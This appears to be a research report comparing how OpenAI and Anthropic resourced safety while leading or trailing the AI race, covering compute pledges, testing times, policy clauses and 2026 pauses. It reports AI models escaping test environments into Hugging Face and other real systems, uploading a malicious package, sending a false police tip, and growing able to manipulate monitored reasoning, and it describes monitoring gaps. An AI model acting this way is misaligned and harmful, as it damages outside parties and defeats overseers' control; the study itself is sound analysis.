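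### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, while GPT-4 was well ahead of rival models, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

OpenAI had promised a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the commitment would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then and therefore promised 20. If its total grew to 300 units a year later and 900 a year after that, OpenAI could keep its promise with the same 20 units, which would be less than 7% of the total and then about 2%.

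Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI did not deliver even that. Speaking anonymously, they said that the team never came close to getting 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the figure.

Leike gave a similar account under his own name when he resigned that month. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" at times, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As head of the team, he knew what it had asked for, but he was also leaving after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders.

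Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a letter to US senators that July, OpenAI wrote that it was keeping its commitment, and that this commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. Under the broader definition, it could count work that it needed to do anyway to sell ChatGPT.

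OpenAI's letter gave no figures that an outsider could check. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still supply the full amount. The reports describe OpenAI refusing to supply chips early, when doing so would have been a much larger sacrifice than it would be now. GPT-4 was still the best model in the world for most of that early period, so a lead was clearly not enough to get the team its chips.

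The lead did produce one commitment that lasted. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which set out which safety test results would stop it from releasing a model or developing it further. This restricted OpenAI little at the time, because no model was close to the highest thresholds.

### A week for GPT-4o

By March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had roughly caught up with GPT-4. OpenAI announced its next main model, GPT-4o, on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

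The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests took nine days, that safety staff worked 20-hour days, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its assessment, eventually published, rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as a medium risk, which would not have blocked the release. The model was also a smaller advance in capability than GPT-4 had been, so it arguably needed less testing. But setting a launch date before the tests makes it hard to act on a bad result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams in a close race behave in much the same way.

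Sutskever and Leike left the same week as the launch. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year into its four-year project and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute that view, and he said he wanted to publish more freely, so the closure is weaker evidence that OpenAI cut safety resources. Pressure from a rival is not an obvious explanation either, because OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, a month earlier and was probably in the lead again.

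### Days of testing, and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's new models for dangerous capabilities had only days to do so, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and care.

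OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days later, gives the company's reasoning. Because it was releasing better models more often, it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with deeper investigations from time to time. Automation is a fair reason to spend less time on familiar dangers, but a poor substitute for months of open-ended work by experts, who may find a danger that nobody has written a test for.

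The new version also contained a clause about rivals. If another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
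- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that the 2023 version of OpenAI's policy had no clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if rivals release high-risk AI. Several other labs have similar clauses. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the change to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly.

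OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can get the same help from another. But the clause could permit a large drop in safety. If a rival blocks 90% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 91% and remain more protective than the rival. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, it would let through 90 instead of 10.

Whether that increases the overall risk depends on who is using the model. A determined attacker would have used the rival's model anyway, but someone in a mental health crisis will probably use whichever chatbot they already have. Williams and colleagues point out that harms of the second kind grow with the number of users, although OpenAI's framework covers only much larger disasters. They also doubt that a company can judge a rival's safeguards accurately, since much of the information is secret, and warn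 that several small adjustments could add up.

A lab with a long lead cannot use this clause until a rival catches up and has a model that is dangerous enough. Company policy therefore allows safeguards to weaken as a lead disappears, which is the pattern the racing models predict.

In other ways the 2025 framework was stricter, or at least clearer. It put more emphasis on models that might act against their makers' wishes inside the company. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this and the better structure, but thought the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it contained too little about how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

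OpenAI also strengthened some safeguards as the race got closer. In June 2025, as its models approached the framework's High threshold for biological risk, it expanded its testing and added security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. The delays show that the company could put off profitable products when its leaders thought the reason, in this case competition from a rival, was urgent enough. Press accounts of his memo don't show that OpenAI took anything away from safety.

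### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their controlled environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the attack caught OpenAI officials unawares.

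Part of the reason may be that OpenAI did not monitor every test and training run in which a model could use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits this gap and says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including its largest training runs and models that staff used internally.

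OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that tests of Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the breach, suggested it might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that point until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

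On 18 August, OpenAI described the full slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many experiments with Astra. OpenAI said that tightening its security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

When GPT-6 Astra came out, its two-point margin on the capabilities index was equivalent to a lead of about four to seven weeks. A complete two-week halt would have used up 30% to 50% of that lead. The actual halt was partial, so OpenAI probably lost less, but the halt was still a much larger sacrifice than publishing a new policy.

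The slowdown was also short for Astra itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached this level, but it was still rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

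### Monitoring and vetoes

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small programs that check a model's internal activity with each token (roughly a word) it produces. If they detect something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore have up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is a long time for a system that can hack into other companies.

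The monitoring uses computing equal to about 20% of the inference computing (running models rather than training them) that it covers. This is a different measure from the 20% of 2023. If the monitored work made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, for example, monitoring would use the equivalent of 2% of the total. OpenAI also said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason, but Axios gives no figure for this, so the total share of its computing that OpenAI devotes to safety is unknown.

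In September OpenAI went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to explain in writing why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before starting or continuing it. Under the procedure Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head of safety and the chief scientist are among those who can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, training stops automatically.

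OpenAI's procedure puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, which NASA failed to do before Challenger's last flight. The written dissent resembles the US Navy's practice of seeking out opposing views. But some of the reviewers run OpenAI's research and are responsible for its progress, and OpenAI was still implementing the procedure when it published it.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, closing the gap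 it had admitted in August. On 16 November OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would begin examining its models and safeguards from inside the company.

OpenAI's organisation may have changed in the opposite direction. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the breach. OpenAI denies this and says its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now lead the work on different dangers. Microsoft made a comparable change in 2014 and its security later slipped, but OpenAI still has one person in charge of safety.

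Critics also question how much power OpenAI wants outsiders to have over it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Axios, accuses the company of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI voluntarily invited the assessors who started in November.

### How well the timelines match

| Period | OpenAI's position | Safety time and resources |
|---|---|---|
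| August 2022 to March 2023 | Has GPT-4, which no rival can match | More than six months of testing |
| March 2023 to early 2024 | Far ahead in public | Pledges computing power but reportedly withholds it; writes its first framework |
| May 2024 | Rivals have caught up | About a week to test GPT-4o; Superalignment ends |
| April 2025 | Close race | Days for some testers; clause on rivals |
| December 2025 | Behind Google on many tests | "Code red", with no known change to safety |
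| July to September 2026 | Narrowly behind, then narrowly ahead | Partial pause, much wider monitoring, safety vetoes |
| November 2026 | Narrowly behind on the capabilities index | Outside assessors, training cut off from the internet |

OpenAI's lead seems to have given its testers more time, but not its safety researchers more computing power. Until 2025, testing time fits quite well with the view that a lead gives a company more resources for safety, since it fell from months to days as OpenAI's rivals caught up. Computing power for safety research fits that view badly, because most of the reported refusals of requests for it came while OpenAI was far ahead.

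If only public models count, the events of 2026 do not fit at all with the idea that a secure lead makes a company safer. OpenAI made its most costly known safety changes when Anthropic's best public model was slightly ahead of its own. But OpenAI knew how good Astra was, and it revealed an even stronger model within days of Astra's release. It may have felt more secure than the public rankings suggested, though it could not know what its rivals were also holding back.

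The breach forced OpenAI to make some changes at once, while the slowdown on Astra followed from a threshold in a policy that OpenAI had first published in December 2023, during its longest lead. Axios reports that OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the breach, and the policy gives that denial some support. A lab with a comfortable lead can apparently write rules that restrain it later, when it is under more pressure. But it can also rewrite those rules in the meantime, as OpenAI did when it added the clause about rivals.

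### Why the lead bought so little

OpenAI's staff worked hard during the year GPT-4 led the field, but mostly on products. The company released a faster and cheaper version of the model, gave ChatGPT a voice and the ability to interpret images, and opened a store for customised chatbots. Laziness is therefore an unlikely explanation for how it resourced safety in 2023.

There is more evidence of carelessness in 2026, when the race was close. OpenAI left some tool-using models unmonitored and did not expect what happened. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* praises the company for pausing internal use of another model to build safeguards, and for saying so publicly. But he thinks people in the field have become numb to misbehaving models and respond only when one interferes with a planned use. This numbness is close to what Vaughan found at NASA, and it didn't require a secure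 lead.

Customer demand explains more of the chip shortage. In November 2023 so many people wanted ChatGPT's paid version that Altman temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. OpenAI had the best model by a wide margin, but its lead brought little of the spare computing power that safety researchers needed. Even so, the 20% pledge was meant to reserve computing power before customers could use it up, and OpenAI's leaders could have enforced it.

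A company can also put its users' preferences ahead of its testers' judgement even when no rival is involved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and the company went ahead. It withdrew the update within days.

The board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 may have hurt the Superalignment team too. Sutskever voted to dismiss him, then changed his mind after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He lost his board seat, and the team lost much of its influence with the company's leadership. Leike's complaint in May 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months fits this timing. But Anthropic released Claude 3 in the same months, so the effects of the boardroom conflict are hard to separate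 from those of competition. An outside law firm later concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about safety or the pace of development. The conflict also can't explain why testing was still getting shorter in 2025.

The remaining possibility is that OpenAI never considered its lead secure and used it to stay ahead. Google had more money and chips, and merged its two AI laboratories a month after GPT-4's release to catch up. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI decided around 2017 to seek far more computing power than it had planned, because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He gives much the same reason for OpenAI's current focus on AI that improves itself.

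This account, together with the demand for ChatGPT, fits 2023 best. A company that expects a richer rival to overtake it will put scarce chips into products and the next model, even if it has promised them to its safety researchers. The pledge is the main evidence against this account, since a company that felt constantly threatened would hardly offer a fifth of its computing power. But OpenAI made the offer when it expected to have much more computing power soon, and it seems to have resisted when asked to deliver before then.

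Pachocki's essay shows that the conflict is still unresolved. He wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary. One reason is that OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and are getting better at manipulating it. But he also sees a case for training smarter models quickly, because defenders will need them against other people's AI.

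OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), and it has since proposed limits for the whole industry. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on the capabilities index again, and OpenAI was still adding safeguards. A company that cared only about its position might have dropped those safeguards. But only four months had passed since the breach, which was probably too soon for the kind of relapse that Haunschild and her colleagues found at drug companies.

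## Anthropic in front, 2026

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that being at the frontier lets them make the industry safer. The company took the lead in 2026, so its conduct that year is a fair test of the argument. It took several costly precautions, but it also weakened its safety policy, signed very large computing deals and accidentally let its models act on real websites.

### When Anthropic led

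Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and led Epoch AI's capabilities index for the first time in two years, by one point. OpenAI overtook it with GPT-6 Astra about 12 weeks later. At the end of October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #192* (2026) that the public could not yet use the model. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on both indexes.

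Anthropic led for roughly three months in the summer and again from November, and it had little reason to feel secure either time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a rough third quarter for the company, when people disliked several of its other models and Astra impressed them.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But its computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November, nearly seven times what it had left (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic could easily afford precautions that cost only money, so those that used up months, chips or researchers are better evidence of its priorities.

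### Holding back Mythos

In April Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

During those two months, Anthropic's best generally available model was about three points behind OpenAI's. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei counts the delay among the decisions that hurt Anthropic commercially. The harm is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue, which grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters, according to Fortune. Anthropic was also so short of computing power that it might have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone.

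Anthropic may have had little choice but to wait, because its safeguards were unfinished. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool with nothing to stop criminals from using it would risk lawsuits and a clash with the government. Yet that spring OpenAI began general sales of GPT-5.5, which scored only slightly lower than Mythos Preview on the CyberGym hacking test. A single test may understate the difference, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had good reasons to wait, but a less careful company could have released the model sooner.

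The nearest precedent is OpenAI's six months with GPT-4. Anthropic waited only a third as long, but its rivals were much closer.

### Filters and outside evaluators

Anthropic's filters for biology requests are unusually strict, and Mowshowitz calls them "crazy aggressive". Amodei says that Anthropic saw worrying results when it tested how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it has blocked what may have been real attempts. Strict filters also turn away scientists with harmless questions, who may take their business to a rival.

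But Anthropic first switched on this level of protection in May 2025, more than a year before it led the index, so the lead cannot explain it. Some other companies have since added similar filters, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and by November Amodei said the work had begun. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement that month. OpenAI's move fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, although a White House accord had also recommended such steps.

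Evaluators take little time or computing power from a lab. The lab mainly gives up some secrecy, and Anthropic limited how much it gave up by redacting parts of METR's October assessment.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

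Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised sales by a fifth, then by a rough calculation, releasing it six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales, which it can afford. Losing first place might hurt more. Leads on the capabilities index in 2026 ranged from two to ten weeks, so a six-week delay could erase one.

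The delay may reduce Anthropic's lead by less than its length suggests. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has also been slowing down. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet.

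One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic made no real sacrifice, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for the next stage of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, though the staff moves are evidence against it. Another commenter thinks that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would reveal it.

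Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. But Anthropic had a warning about its security in October, when testers from the start-up Cathedral got into its internal messages through another company's software in under 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet. They did not reach any model weights. Anthropic also had a reputation to protect, since its shares had begun trading only 11 days before the announcement.

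These pressures may have contributed to the delay, but no known law or contract required it. Anthropic also did more than it had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz reads its October stock-market filing as implying that it would accept evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is therefore the best evidence from 2026 that Anthropic will give up time for safety while it is ahead.

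The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve its successors is a much smaller sacrifice. Between June and November, the company released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If the rule had applied to all three, it would have kept the newest model out of this research for six weeks in about five months, and researchers could have used the previous model in the meantime. Some of each wait would also overlap with tests that Anthropic runs anyway. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

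### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version without this commitment. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the main change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if another company has done so first.

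The research organisation GovAI also disliked the change at first, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the organisation came to a more positive view because Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard and added regular reports on overall risk and a detailed list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, and the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, although its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for some external review.

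The new policy also commits Anthropic to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and would cost about the same. OpenAI's policy says it could loosen its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic was behind when it dropped the promise, so it was not complacent about its position. Promising to stop while others continue is a precaution that especially hurts a company's chances in a close race, so the change fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

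Customers may also have pushed Anthropic into the retreat on data retention that Zarkesh criticises. Keeping records of what customers send helps a lab detect misuse, but many businesses don't want their data kept. Mowshowitz lists problems over data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's difficulties.

If pressure explains these retreats, Anthropic could have restored the promise to pause when it took the lead in June, but it did not. In November it held back a training run because its safeguards fell short, which had a similar effect to the promise. However, Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, while the old policy required it to wait until the safeguards were good enough or rewrite the policy in public.

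### Tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Researchers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the tests had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. Gangwar (2026) also mentions this incident in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

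Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. In October Anthropic reported this along with other unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

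This was carelessness. Nobody had made sure the hacking tests were sealed off, and nobody noticed the false tip for weeks. Several of the incidents came to light while Anthropic was narrowly ahead, as the complacency view would predict.

However, the other labs' records make the lead an unlikely cause. OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July, when OpenAI was slightly behind. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and Meta had no lead that could have made it complacent. Four labs in different positions made much the same mistake, perhaps because they were all rushing or had failed to notice how quickly their models were getting better at hacking.

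### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied publicly. The table is based on Mowshowitz's account of the exchange.

| Calvin's objection | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow the frontier |
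| 2. It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
| 5. Its February policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| 6. It wrote a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models | The same |
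| 7. It told Congress that the hacking incidents came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then retreated from this | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| 8. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| 9. It gave Congress a draft bill that would override many state laws | The same |

The first four items are the clearest evidence that Anthropic has been extending its lead, or trying to gain one. Amodei's answer to them is partly reasonable, because computing contracts take years to arrange. But the October filing came a month after his call to slow down, and Mowshowitz concludes from it that "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, was still Anthropic's core plan. Anthropic warned in the filing that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Lawyers include every serious risk to a business in such documents,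 so the warning may be exaggerated. Even so, Anthropic was hardly planning to slow down much by choice.

The letter to Congress was careless or self-serving. Anthropic's own review in September judged the models' behaviour misaligned, so blaming the test setup alone gave Congress an incomplete account. The comment about second place reflects a belief that staying ahead is a duty, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a company behind the leader can still raise standards. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that racing to be first and racing to set an example push rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful.

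The dispute over the draft bill is mostly about lobbying. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill put earlier proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules than the federal government.

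Amodei also gave a list of his own, which he thinks far outweighs Calvin's. Besides the biology filters and the delay to Mythos, it includes:

- Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, at a time when regulation was unpopular;
- a dispute with the US Defense Department;
- its support for export controls, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- a recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

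Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive. He also thinks that in several cases Anthropic had no real choice because of other considerations, which were sometimes not visible to the public.

In most of Amodei's items, Anthropic lost sales, stock or political goodwill. Only the restriction on Mythos held back a new model. Calvin's first four items are about speed, so both men can be right. Anthropic had given up a good deal of money for safety while working as fast as it could on the next model. The November delay, a month after this exchange, weakens Calvin's case because Anthropic also gave up time and researchers.

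### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had dropped in February. The Next Web reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

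The accusation about racing is largely fair, given what Mowshowitz found in the filing. But the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what a safe company would do. A company can also deserve the criticism and still be more careful than its rivals. The statement is therefore poor evidence of whether leading made Anthropic better or worse.

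Amodei announced the delay 12 days later. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have already decided to wait when the statement appeared, but the criticism gave it another reason to make the decision public.

### What the filings disclose

In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section was about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor guide to concern, because a company may later be sued over a risk it left out. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the document and plays down what it would sacrifice for safety. Rijo reports that Anthropic added text about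 AI safety in November.

The filings show that Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It is much harder for investors to work out what share of its research spending goes to safety. US accounting rules require a company to report its spending on research and development but not to separate out safety research, so experiments on controlling models and on making them faster can appear in the same total. The best public figure, 6% of research computing in one week of July, comes from a separate Anthropic publication.

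Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who controls the company, and so who could stop it from using its lead to work on safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

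Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to punish the founders for a delay. Like the protected managers whom Bertrand and Mullainathan studied, Anthropic's managers have secure jobs, far more secure than the company's lead. That security made it easier to announce a costly delay less than two weeks after the company went public. It would protect the founders equally well if they chose to race. The trust is a limited check on them because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

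### How well the lead explains Anthropic's choices

| Decision or incident in 2026 | Anthropic's position at the time | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drops its promise to pause, February | Behind | Gives up a precaution under pressure |
| Restricts Mythos, April to June | Behind in public, perhaps level or ahead in private | Safety reinvestment |
| Computing deals and AI-led research, all year | Behind, then ahead, then behind, then ahead | Extending the lead, or trying to win one |
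| Test incidents and false police tip, disclosed July to October | Mostly narrowly ahead | Carelessness that its rivals shared |
| Outside evaluators, autumn | Behind, then ahead | Safety measure that costs little time |
| Draft bill, October | Behind | Lobbying, neither carelessness nor speed |
| Delays training and moves staff, November | Ahead | Safety reinvestment |

Anthropic took its two most expensive precautions when it had some reason to think it had the best model anywhere. When it was behind, it dropped its promise to pause. This modestly supports the view that a lead helps a well-meaning company pay for safety.

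The summer fits this explanation less well. Anthropic was first on the index for about 12 weeks and is not known to have delayed a model or moved large numbers of researchers to safety work in that time. If a lead were enough, Anthropic could have taken the November steps in July. By November its models had caused several public accidents, OpenAI had shown that a lab could slow down without collapsing, and many of Anthropic's own supporters were criticising it. Any of these might have mattered as much as its place on the index.

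The delay is also small compared with Anthropic's plans to go faster. It will last at least six weeks, while the computing contracts run for years. Amodei has described the delay as a way to meet a higher standard before training the next generation of models, which Anthropic still intends to train in January.

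## Would a leader that slows down reduce the risk?

Anthropic chose to delay its next model, but a leader might also slow down because no rival is close behind. That could still help the public by giving people more time to prepare for a more dangerous model. How much it helps depends on whether secure leaders do slow down, whether their rivals then slow down too, and whether anyone uses the extra time to prepare.

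### Whether secure leaders slow down

A monopolist has less to gain from a better product than a newcomer does, because the new product would replace the one it already sells. Arrow made this point, known as the replacement effect, in 1962. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from the only product of its kind and could build a better version that would earn $130 million. The company would gain only $30 million a year, while a newcomer with the same idea could gain up to $130 million. If the work cost the equivalent of $50 million a year, the newcomer would do it and the established company would not.

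The effect matters less for larger advances. If the better version would earn $1 billion a year, it is worth $900 million to an established company already earning $100 million and $1 billion to a newcomer, so both have good reason to hurry. A lab has little to lose by waiting if it expects its next model to be only slightly better than the current one, but it has almost as much to gain as a newcomer if it expects the model to transform the economy. Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could make the invention, whereas a leader with a rival close behind would hurry to protect the $100 million it already earns.

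Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, tested the idea on PC processors, where Intel and AMD made 95% of sales. They built a model of the two companies and their customers, fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004, and then simulated the industry without AMD. In that simulation, processors improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices left consumers $12 billion a year worse off.

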